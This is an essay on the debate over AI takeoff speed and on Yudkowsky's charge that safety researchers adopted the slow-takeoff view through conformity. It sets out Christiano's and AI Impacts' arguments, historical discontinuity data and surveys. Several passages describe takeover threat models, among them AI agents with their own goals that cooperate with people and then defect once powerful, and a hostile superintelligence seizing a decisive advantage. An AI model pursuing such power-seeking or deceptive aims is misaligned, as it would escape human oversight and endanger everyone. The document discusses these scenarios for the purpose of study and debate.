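# The accusation that AI safety researchers adopted the slow-takeoff view through conformity, and the replies

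## What was disputed, who took part, and what the accusation claims

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will last. From about 2018, opinion among people who work on AI safety (the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe) appeared to shift from a takeoff of days or weeks towards one of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued for a sudden takeoff. He and others at or near the institute he co-founded said that the gradual view had spread because it was comfortable and respectable and because few people spoke against it, rather than because of good arguments.

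### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts hours to months and gives little warning in the economy beforehand. A slow (soft or gradual) takeoff lasts years, during which AI systems weaker than the final ones already have very large effects. Both camps expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about what happens just before that, and so about how much time people will have to study dangerous systems while those systems are still weak enough that people could survive a mistake.

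The word "slow" has caused confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The "slow" takeoff in the later dispute is moderate on that scale. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, partly because policymakers who hear "slow" may conclude that transformative AI is far away.

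The most widely used definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became the main defender of the gradual view. As Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, put it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. A steady growth rate *g* doubles output in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives:

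| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | about 8 years |
| 19% | about 4 years |
| 41% | about 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of 19% a year would double output in four years, taking it from 100 to 119, 142, 169 and then 201. If growth reached 100% a year only after that, takeoff would be slow. If growth stayed at 3% until some machine multiplied output tenfold in a month, takeoff would be fast. The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which output doubles.

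A slow takeoff, in this sense, is a period in which the world economy grows several times faster than it does now and then faster still. Christiano argued that the label is misleading because, on his view, AI has a larger impact on the world, and has it sooner, than on the fast-takeoff view. In the live chatroom commentary that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous. "Sooner" is right if one counts backwards from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), since slow takeoff puts big effects before that date. But counting forwards from the present, he wrote, people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact later than he does. He also objected to Christiano's description of the fast-takeoff view as growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone dies, without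 an economic boom first.

The test has a weakness that affects both camps. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, AI accounts for 0.2 of an output of 100 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output in successive years is 100, 105, 126 and 309. It more than doubles in the final year, after rising by only about a third over the previous four. This world fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though AI grew at a steady rate.

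### Continuity and self-improvement

The test is based on a more general idea called the continuity view, which is that very powerful AI will come after slightly less powerful AI whose effects are nearly as large. The view allows for very rapid change. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with two graphs of a cliff. One is a true step, where the line jumps straight from the bottom to the top. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, though it passes through every height in between. Someone who holds the continuity view may expect the second kind, and expect it soon.

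At first, Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a more abrupt takeoff was recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. Christiano accepted this too, and the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* records both men as expecting an "intelligence explosion". They disagreed about how it would begin. Christiano pictured AI first doubling the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together fit inside two years. That is fast, but people could see what was happening early on, because AI would overtake human researchers when the two were about equally fast.

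Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to nuclear reactors. In a chain reaction each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio between their sizes. At a factor of 0.999 the reaction dies away, while at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. After ten thousand generations, a tiny, continuous difference in design determines whether a hundred neutrons have dwindled to practically none or become about two million. He concluded that AI that is mediocre at improving itself may well come before AI that is great at it, as Christiano said, but perhaps by only a month or an hour. Much of the technical dispute is about whether the gap would instead be years, and it can be hard to say what observation would settle it.

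### The parties and the places

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and it remained the institution most associated with the fast-takeoff view. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI during the dispute, and Rob Bensinger, who handled much of its communication, also took part. The other side had no single institution. Christiano worked at the AI company OpenAI when he wrote his essay and later founded his own research group. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, doubted how far Yudkowsky's abstract arguments applied to real systems but did not defend every part of Christiano's picture. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety in this period. His colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote its 2020 report on biological anchors, a method of forecasting AI from the amount of computation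 that brains and evolution used.

Much of AI safety's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. When Yudkowsky complained about people who accepted gradualist essays too readily, he mostly meant members of EA. The complaint is interesting partly because EA is connected to a large funder, and people may drift towards the opinions of those who fund their field without being asked to.

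The argument took place almost entirely outside academic journals. Christiano published on his personal blog and, with *Arguments about fast takeoff*, brought the topic to the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. That forum shares its posts with LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded for discussions of rationality. The most important exchanges were private chatroom conversations in late 2021, which MIRI then published on both forums and on the effective altruists' own forum. MIRI (2021) describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", and they include digressions and flashes of temper. In MIRI's summary, Christiano's position is that something like GPT-3, the language model of 2020, already contains the essential technology of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks humans can, and that scaling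 it up will predictably increase its impact over the coming decades. Yudkowsky's position is that nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that when someone finds out, AGI will surprise people and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

### The debate of 2008

The two sides inherited their positions from an earlier debate. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", as the description of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* puts it. Yudkowsky thought that one AI in one project might improve itself past the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, with none getting so far ahead, and he thought that the first such machines would be uploaded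 human brains. They debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky set out his case more formally in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI's collected edition of the debate runs to more than 700 pages. Scott Alexander, whose blog is widely read in the same circles, compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Scopes Trial. He writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano has since taken over the gradualist side.

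Yudkowsky later gave a mixed verdict on his 2008 argument. Companies had made great gains in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, simply by applying more computation, without self-improvement. In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that his argument had been sound about how far an AI could go once it was already capable, but that other things had happened first. He blamed himself for being influenced by "the whole audience that was nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments". He had spent his effort on persuading that audience when he should have asked how reality might differ from his beliefs in either direction. He used almost the same words about a nodding audience when he complained about Christiano's readers.

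### Four claims in one

That complaint is easy to take as a single assertion, but it contains four, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Opinion among AI safety researchers moved from fast takeoff towards slow takeoff.
2. The published arguments for slow takeoff were too weak to explain the move.
3. Comfort, status, deference or a lack of opposition explains it.
4. The slow-takeoff view is false.

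Deference here means believing something because a trusted person believes it, without having judged the arguments oneself. Social proof is closely related and means taking other people's apparent belief, or their calm, as evidence about what is true. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that when he leaves such essays unanswered, people "find them comforting and nod along". He also described an unspoken pressure against being so immodest as to think that anyone might get far ahead of everyone else. Both remarks belong to the third claim.

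The first three claims could all be true and the fourth still false. Suppose every researcher who changed sides in 2018 did so because Christiano was well regarded and nobody senior had replied to him. That would be a poor way to form an opinion, but it would not affect how fast takeoff goes, which depends on the returns to computation and on how much companies invest in AI before it becomes dangerous. A student who copies from the best pupil in the class is often right. If the first three claims were true, however, the number of believers would add little evidence for slow takeoff, because when a hundred people defer to one, their agreement carries about as much weight as that one person's judgment. Conversely, slow takeoff could be false even if everyone who believed it had read the arguments carefully.

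The first three claims also do not strictly follow from one another. The average opinion in a fast-growing field can change without any member changing their mind, if newcomers arrive with different views. Weak published arguments do not show that people changed their minds without good reason, because many had reasons that did not appear in any essay. An engineer who had watched each larger model do slightly better than the last had some evidence for continuity, whether or not Christiano's essays were convincing. Establishing the third claim requires evidence of how particular people came to their beliefs, which is harder to find than essays.

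The second claim, that the arguments were too weak to have persuaded a reasonable person, can only be tested by judging the arguments. The people most willing to do that already had a view on takeoff. Yudkowsky found Christiano's reasoning invalid at nearly every step. Christiano called the models behind Yudkowsky's picture "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on it.

The first claim needs care because the size of the supposed consensus is in doubt. In a 2018 forum post, Christiano wrote that lots of people in the AI safety community had "strongly opposing views" to his, so he apparently did not think the field agreed with him. Two years later, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argued that the degree of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff had changed since the older writings but the basic assumptions had not. People also meant different things by "slow" and "fast" takeoff. *Distinguishing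 definitions of takeoff* reports that when its author asked people who argued for one or the other to make the terms precise, they often meant something quite different from what he had supposed.

The wiki comparison of scenarios shows that a count of who holds the slow-takeoff view depends on which question is used. It separates four questions: whether the world changes greatly before AI reaches a critical threshold, whether an intelligence explosion follows, whether one project suddenly has far better AI than everyone else combined, and whether one project can get massively ahead by any route. Christiano and Yudkowsky give opposite answers to all but the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wrote a good deal on the subject, is listed as agreeing with Christiano on the first three and with Yudkowsky on the last, although, according to the page, he had several scenarios in mind. A survey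 only about discontinuity would put him with the gradualists, while one about whether a single project could come to dominate the world would put him with MIRI.

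## 2017 to 2018: the essays for gradual takeoff, and Yudkowsky's account of social proof

The better the published arguments for gradual takeoff were, the less the change in opinion needs a social explanation. In February 2018, Christiano argued for gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. At about the same time, AI Impacts made a similar case in an essay on whether to expect a sudden jump in progress around AGI. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had published an essay and a book about how groups of intelligent people fail to act on what they can see. Neither was about takeoff speed, but he later drew on both to explain why Christiano's view was popular.

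### The argument of *Takeoff speeds*

Christiano's basic argument for the continuity view has two steps. A slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and it will bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. In most of the rest of the essay, he replies to arguments for fast takeoff, each under a one-line summary that the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano preserves.

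Few people would deny that a worse version comes first. The argument depends on the claim that the worse version would matter almost as much, which Christiano supported mainly by pointing to how technology usually develops. He thought the historical record supported it very well, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Even if both claims are true, they establish the order of events but not the length of the gap. Christiano expected AI that could support 50% growth a year to come years, rather than months, before AI that could support 100%, but that estimate does not follow from the two claims.

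Humans are the obvious counterexample to gradual takeoff, because we have affected the world vastly more than chimpanzees, whose brains have nearly all the same machinery. Christiano replied that evolution selects for individuals' reproductive success one generation at a time, not for usefulness, and that the ability of human groups to build science and industry was nearly an accident. He argued that AI developers will aim at usefulness from the start, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

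He also set a limit on how strongly the leap from chimpanzees to humans supports the view that intelligence by its nature comes in jumps. If that view is true, the leap is no surprise. If it is false, there is still some probability *p* that evolution would have produced such a leap, because it was not selecting for usefulness. The leap can therefore multiply the odds that the view is true by at most 1/*p*. Someone who began at 10% and sets *p* at one half should end no higher than about 18%. With *p* at one tenth, the ceiling is about 53%. Christiano's reply therefore works well for readers who already find his story about evolution likely, and much less well for others. He gave reasons for the story but did not estimate its probability.

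The human case also shows that fairly small changes to an ape's brain can have enormous effects, whatever evolution was optimising for. Christiano's argument requires developers to find weak forms of such a change years before the strong form. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* defended him by distinguishing the goal of optimisation from skill at pursuing it. On this view, developers could be as clumsy as evolution and still make continuous progress, provided they kept judging their systems by how useful they were. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critic tested Christiano's reply and moved only slightly towards believing in very fast takeoff. The critic also expected that settling the question would change little in AI safety work, because even Christiano's takeoff was much faster than any mainstream view predicted. The post calls Christiano's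 reply influential, which could reflect persuasion or deference, but the critic clearly examined the argument closely before deciding how much to believe it.

Others expected a jump because AGI might depend on a "secret sauce", a single insight that makes everything work where nothing worked before. Christiano answered that few past technologies had been like this, and that AI applications so far, the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. His answer is an empirical claim, but his essay contains no count to support it. He asked the other side for its best historical examples.

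He made the same argument against the idea of a universality threshold, a point past which a system can go on learning more or less anything. If universality is so valuable, he argued, designers will accept higher costs and slower systems to get it early, and the first universal systems will be weak. He also believed that people could already build universal AIs if they tried, but wrote that the argument was too complicated to give there and that his case did not depend on it. He wrote that he did not yet understand the argument that understanding might "click" all at once, and was unsure whether it had any merit.

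He answers the point about recursive self-improvement by saying that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones, and he argues similarly about deployment. Present-day AI is slow to put to use and very powerful AI will be quick, so AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time. Both replies apply the basic argument to a narrower case and leave open how long the intermediate stage lasts.

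The argument about investors goes further, because it gives a reason why people would exploit the intermediate stage. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever first trains a powerful system could immediately run a huge number of copies. Christiano replied to this worry that if someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise $X/2 to train one that would merely transform the world. That investor would have collected six months of absurd profits.

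The reasoning requires half the money to buy close to half the capability, rather than a system that falls just short of being useful. Investors have to see the opportunity, customers and regulators have to accept the product quickly enough for it to earn money, and the owner has to be able to control it. Six months is also much shorter than the four-year doubling Christiano used to define slow takeoff. Repeating the step eight times would cover four years, but the eighth project would cost only $X/256, and he did not argue that an AI so cheap would affect the world economy.

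Near the end Christiano considered whether the arguments for fast takeoff might be convincing together even if none was convincing alone. He thought not, because each was consistent with continuous change and so did not undermine it. This is a reasonable defense of a strong starting assumption, but the assumption needs its own support. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. The old arguments had been public for ten years, so they cannot by themselves explain why anyone changed their mind in 2018. The new arguments could explain it, as could a decade of deep learning or the fact that a respected AI safety researcher was now making the case.

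### How often technology jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts tried to supply the missing support in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. They measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare to them on any measure people cared about. They had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. They called the resulting base rate, the frequency to assume before considering anything specific to AI, "extremely low".

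They then went through eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing. But they called the question open, and under nearly every argument they wrote what would change their minds. On the intelligence explosion, for instance, they said that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate anything, but that the argument could be strong if quantitative models of the loop implied very fast growth. They also admitted that they had not investigated whether AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, was a jump.

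One of their replies generalises Christiano's point about investors. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and the best guns now manage 100. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach 500. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money barely changes even though bullet speed jumps. The argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts said they did not know how well supported it was. If it is right, economic measures should be smoother than technical ones, and the continuity view is mostly a claim about economic and military effects.

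AI Impacts finished its historical survey two years later. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a research page begun in 2015 and last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. At each point in a trend, the researchers compared actual progress with what the earlier rate predicted. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, they counted that as 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

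| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 (53%) |
| A hundred years or more | 15 (39%) |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 12 (32%) |

Ten events caused the large robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. Anyone who relied on the "extremely low" base rate in 2018 was relying on unfinished work. Grace, who led the reporting of that work, later wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that such jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

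It is less clear how far the revision should move anyone towards fast takeoff. The researchers had picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, its compiler assumed that a stricter reviewer would uphold a third of those, which would make the rate 8%.

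The survey also supports two quite different estimates of how likely a sudden jump is. Large robust jumps occurred about once per trend per thousand years, so the chance of one in a given trend and decade is about 1%. But about 14% of all the progress in these trends came from such jumps. The 1% figure suits someone asking whether anything dramatic will happen to a technology soon. The 14% figure is more relevant to someone who already expects AI to improve enormously, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky did, and is asking whether the improvement will come all at once.

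The individual cases also support both sides. Nuclear weapons were around 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much destruction a given sum of money could buy. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. That fits Christiano's expectation that broad measures of impact will change more smoothly than narrow ones. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

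Yudkowsky could point to the transatlantic flight of 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. According to Grace, if a plane as fast as the Wright brothers' first one had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. By 1919 planes were far faster, and the first to get across averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. So the record jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Much of the two men's disagreement was about whether AI has to pass a similar threshold before it can do much in the world, and a survey of past technologies cannot settle that.

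### The smoke-filled room

In October 2017, four months before Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* described a 1968 experiment by the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. By Yudkowsky's account, students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

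If each student in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, all three would have failed to respond only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, or about 1.6%. Someone should have responded in about 98% of groups, but someone did in only three of the eight. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Yudkowsky explained it as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky over nothing, so each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm gets people to leave, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not recall any time he had left a building because of an alarm and there had been a fire. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

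He argued that AI would never provide such an alarm. The signs would remain open to dispute however close AGI came, and people who waited until it was socially safe to worry would wait too long. His historical cases were Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi. Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he was flying two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and within three years he had a working reactor. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) passed the argument on to supporters as a choice between acting without an alarm and acting too late.

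Yudkowsky was arguing against confidence that AGI was far off. He recalled a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that it was far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do with AI within two years. After a silence, one panelist tentatively named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another a score of 80% or 90% on a test of common-sense reading. He concluded that the panel's agreement had been "socially desirable verbal behavior", meant to dampen hype and please the audience, and had not come from any model of progress.

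He also cited a 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. They gave a 50% chance of every occupation being automated within 121 years, but when asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The 77-year gap is good evidence that the respondents had no stable forecast. It is much weaker evidence that they were saying what they thought others wanted to hear, because tiredness, haste or the wording alone could have produced it. The silence on the panel is ambiguous in the same way, since a researcher who had never tried to forecast two years ahead would also have needed a moment to think.

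### Modest epistemology

A month later Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when it is reasonable to think you know better than the experts. He argued against what he called modest epistemology, the rule that you should rarely trust your own reasoning over the views of experts or peers. The rule is appealing because if nine equally able people look at the same evidence and disagree with you, the mistake is probably yours. Yudkowsky objected that the rule is only as good as the group you defer to, and that you can often tell in advance where a group is likely to fail by looking at what its members gain or lose by being right.

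His leading example was the Bank of Japan. He had sided with a minority of economists who thought its monetary policy was far too tight, and he noted that the people making the decisions had little to lose personally if the economy did badly. The bank later loosened its policy, and he took the results as evidence that he had been right. He also thought much modesty came from motives that have little to do with truth, namely fear of the embarrassment of trying and failing, and resentment of people who claim more status than the group has granted them.

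The book provided a second way to criticise essays like those of 2018. Arguing from base rates means setting aside the details of one's own case and asking how similar cases turned out, which is close to what a modest person would do. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky later mocked readers who nodded at the "wise humility and outside viewing" of such arguments. But whether a base rate is well chosen doesn't depend on the character of the person using it. AI Impacts' first estimate was too low because the researchers had looked at too few cases, and they found this out by looking at more.

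If someone thinks that the leading figures at MIRI are wrong about takeoff, the book's advice equally allows them to trust their own reasoning, as Yudkowsky did about the Bank of Japan. To use the advice against the gradualists in particular, he would have needed to show that AI safety researchers had poor incentives on this question, and that those incentives favoured slow takeoff over fast.

### What the explanation can support

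By early 2018, Yudkowsky already had an explanation for why a view he thought wrong might spread. People would treat each other's calm as evidence, and those with doubts would be too modest to trust them. The explanation is plausible because both things do happen, but it is hard to show that they happened in this case.

Latané and Darley could draw a conclusion because they controlled who was in the room with each student and knew that the smoke was real. In 2018 nobody knew how takeoff would go, and nobody had a group of researchers who had studied the arguments alone to compare with those who had also seen their colleagues' reactions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether people agree because a good essay persuaded them or because they copied one another.

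The social proof explanation also depends on whose calm the researchers were supposedly copying. If Christiano was right in 2018 that many people in AI safety disagreed with him, the first of them to adopt his view were moving away from their closest colleagues, whereas the students in the smoke experiment copied the people around them. Social proof could still explain the change if these researchers were copying machine learning researchers outside AI safety, most of whom expected nothing sudden, or a few people of high standing such as Christiano himself. These are different claims that need different evidence.

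The experiment also tested what people do, whereas the accusation is about what they believe. On Yudkowsky's reading, the students felt that something was wrong but held back for fear of looking foolish. A researcher who sincerely came to expect a slow takeoff isn't hiding a doubt in this way. The two cases might still be connected by Yudkowsky's idea that people can misread their own beliefs. He compared such people to a sports fan who insists that the home team will win but backs down when offered a bet. If gradualists were like the fan, they should have become vague when asked for specifics.

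Yudkowsky had a further reason to find the explanation attractive. If takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, the world economy will double in four years before anything more drastic happens. That would be about as close to a fire alarm as anyone could expect, though people would argue about the cause. If takeoff is fast, there may be no such signal. The essay about fire alarms and the belief in fast takeoff therefore support each other, and someone who doubts one has some reason to doubt the other.

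Christiano answered the question Yudkowsky had put to the conference panel better than the panel had. He named a measurable event, predicted its order relative to another, and said which order would show that he was wrong. But he gave no date for either event. Both men expected the world economy to keep growing at 3% a year for some time, so the output figures for 2019 and 2020 could not have counted against either man's view.

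## 2019 to early 2021: signs that opinion had moved, and the first accusation

In January 2019 Richard Ngo attended a conference on advanced AI and noticed that the other attendees had very different reasons for thinking AI safety was important. He sorted the reasons into six arguments. The most familiar, from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, was that a superintelligence single-mindedly pursuing almost any goal would be dangerous. Others concerned people misusing AI or the size of the changes it would bring, and someone could accept those without having an opinion about takeoff.

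A month later Tom Adamczewski, who wrote about priorities in effective altruism, published an essay called *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. By his account, the early case for worrying about AI relied on a sudden jump in capability, in which one system gets far ahead before anyone can correct its goals. Several people, including Christiano, were now arguing for much the same worry without assuming a jump. This doesn't show that anyone had stopped expecting one, because people can accept a second argument for a conclusion and still believe the first.

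Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted the older arguments themselves. He raised his doubts in a 2018 talk to effective altruists and at length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. In the classic story, AI leaps from unimpressive to overwhelming with little in between, and one of his objections was that its defenders had not done enough to show why development should go that way. He still thought work on AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders above most areas", because it offered plausible ways to do good and few people were doing it.

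Adamczewski and Garfinkel wrote directly about takeoff, while Ngo's list mentions it only in places. All three wrote about the arguments and did not count how many people held each view.

### Failure scenarios and takeoff views

Much of the later discussion was about *What failure looks like*, a two-part scenario that Christiano published in March 2019. In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and the things they care about but can't measure slowly lose out. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In Part II, training produces patterns inside AI systems that try to expand their own influence, as happens in competitive economies and ecosystems. These patterns can come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns, which he called "going out with a bang". He rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its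 creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The catastrophe a person fears is a poor guide to how fast they expect takeoff to be. In Part II, the final breakdown is sudden, but AI could have been transforming the economy for years before it.

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the best survey from this period to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*, both parts of Christiano's story, war, and misuse. The respondents disagreed widely and most were very unsure of their own answers,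 so the survey found no consensus behind either Christiano's scenarios or Bostrom's.

Those answers are hard to translate into views about takeoff, because the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened. For example, a respondent might give fast takeoff a 20% chance and slow takeoff an 80% chance, but think that fast takeoff would end in catastrophe 50% of the time and slow takeoff only 5% of the time. Fast takeoff then contributes 10 percentage points of risk and slow takeoff 4, so this respondent would put about 71% on fast takeoff as the cause of the catastrophe, despite thinking slow takeoff much more likely. Clarke and his colleagues also asked only once, so their results cannot show whether opinion had moved.

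There are few other records. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts partly because so many opinions in AI safety exist "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". In 2021 a forum post described Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving AI as "later overturned" by some machine learning researchers. A reader objected that many people still held the view, and that the wording suggested a consensus when the disagreement was the same as 13 years before. The exchange is evidence that some people had begun to treat fast takeoff as refuted, and that others objected to this.

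### Filan's question and Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky first made the accusation in a shared document, in reply to Daniel Filan, who was then doing a doctorate on AI safety at Berkeley. Filan had written that "a bunch of people have shifted a bunch" in the type of AI risk that worried them, from the scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom to the one in *What failure looks like*, and that he still didn't "totally get why". In early 2021 Rob Bensinger posted the exchange, with permission, in his shortform, a space on LessWrong for informal notes.

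Yudkowsky called his own explanation bitter. He wrote that after he cut back on talking so that he could do research, people talked a great deal about a different scenario that was nicer to think about, and they kept thinking about it because nobody was arguing them out of it.

More generally, he complained that the community would endlessly produce mistaken arguments that AI would be easy enough to align (to give goals that people would endorse) or that "takeoffs won't be too fast". If he talked people out of one error, somebody would search through the plausible arguments and find another. He had tried to teach people to find the counterarguments themselves, but it had not worked, because refuting each new argument takes a skill and not just a belief that one hopeful scenario is wrong.

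Such a process could mislead fairly careful people. Suppose that a bad argument for a welcome conclusion gets past a community's scrutiny one time in ten. If people try twenty different bad arguments, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The community will then believe the conclusion and be able to cite an argument that survived criticism. This explanation differs from the one Yudkowsky had drawn from the smoke-filled room in 2017 because it doesn't require anyone to copy anyone else.

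The same arithmetic applies to any conclusion a group wants to reach, including the conclusion that its founder was right. To show that the process favours slow takeoff in particular, one has to show that people wanted it to be true and kept trying new arguments until one worked. The claim about skill is also hard to check from outside, because anyone Christiano persuaded would count as lacking the skill, however carefully they had read him.

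Christiano's scenario was not obviously nicer, either. Both parts of *What failure looks like* end badly for humanity, though readers disagree about how badly Part I ends. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, Daniel Kokotajlo summed it up as a world in which everything is fine except that "dumb obedient AIs" pursue what people told them to pursue and not what people really want. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a commentary that draws on a discussion between Ngo and Christiano, rejects this reading. It describes the AIs in Part I as powerful agents with their own goals. People cooperate with them for a time, but the agents start to defect once they have gained enough power. On that reading, someone who moved to Part I had given up one story of AI takeover for a slower one. A slower takeover might still be more comfortable to think about, since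 it seems to leave time to act, but it is less comfortable than Kokotajlo's summary implies.

When Bensinger posted the exchange, he wrote that he was sharing a private reply so that people would know Yudkowsky still found the case for slower takeoff unconvincing. He did not offer it as an adequate public answer to the arguments, and he did not know when or whether MIRI would write one.

### Winning by default

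Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about the outcome but gave a milder explanation for it. He did not believe that people had considered all the arguments and found Part I more likely on balance. He suspected some optimism bias, but thought it mattered more that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano wrote detailed posts about his, so that "in the absence of visible counterarguments Paul wins the debate by default".

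He counted himself among the causes. When Christiano's essay and the similar one from AI Impacts appeared, he had disagreed and thought about writing a point-by-point response. He never did, even after several people asked on the forums whether anyone had seriously answered them. He wrote a series of posts on related questions instead and came to think of those as an indirect reply. Under Bensinger's post he finally gave a summary of his objections:

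- The date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe. World output might double before or after that date, so forecasts of output answer the wrong question.
- Forecasters should first estimate how long AI will take to go from unimpressive to dangerous, and only then ask how its effects will spread through the economy. Starting from the economy, he wrote, is like predicting greenhouse gas emissions by extrapolating temperatures.
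- Jumps in technology do sometimes happen. They are not the default, but they are common enough that one should study how AI works and not rely on comparisons with other inventions.
- If powerful AI is less than about ten years away, there is little time left for a slow takeoff. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come about a year apart, each markedly better than the last, and at that pace AI would cross the range of human ability quickly.

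In the last objection, Kokotajlo doubted slow takeoff because he already expected very powerful AI soon and saw no large economic effects yet. Both he and Christiano used the same definition of slow takeoff, but Kokotajlo thought Christiano reasoned in the opposite direction, taking slow takeoff as given and inferring from the missing effects that powerful AI was further off. Kokotajlo wasn't sure how much weight Christiano put on this argument.

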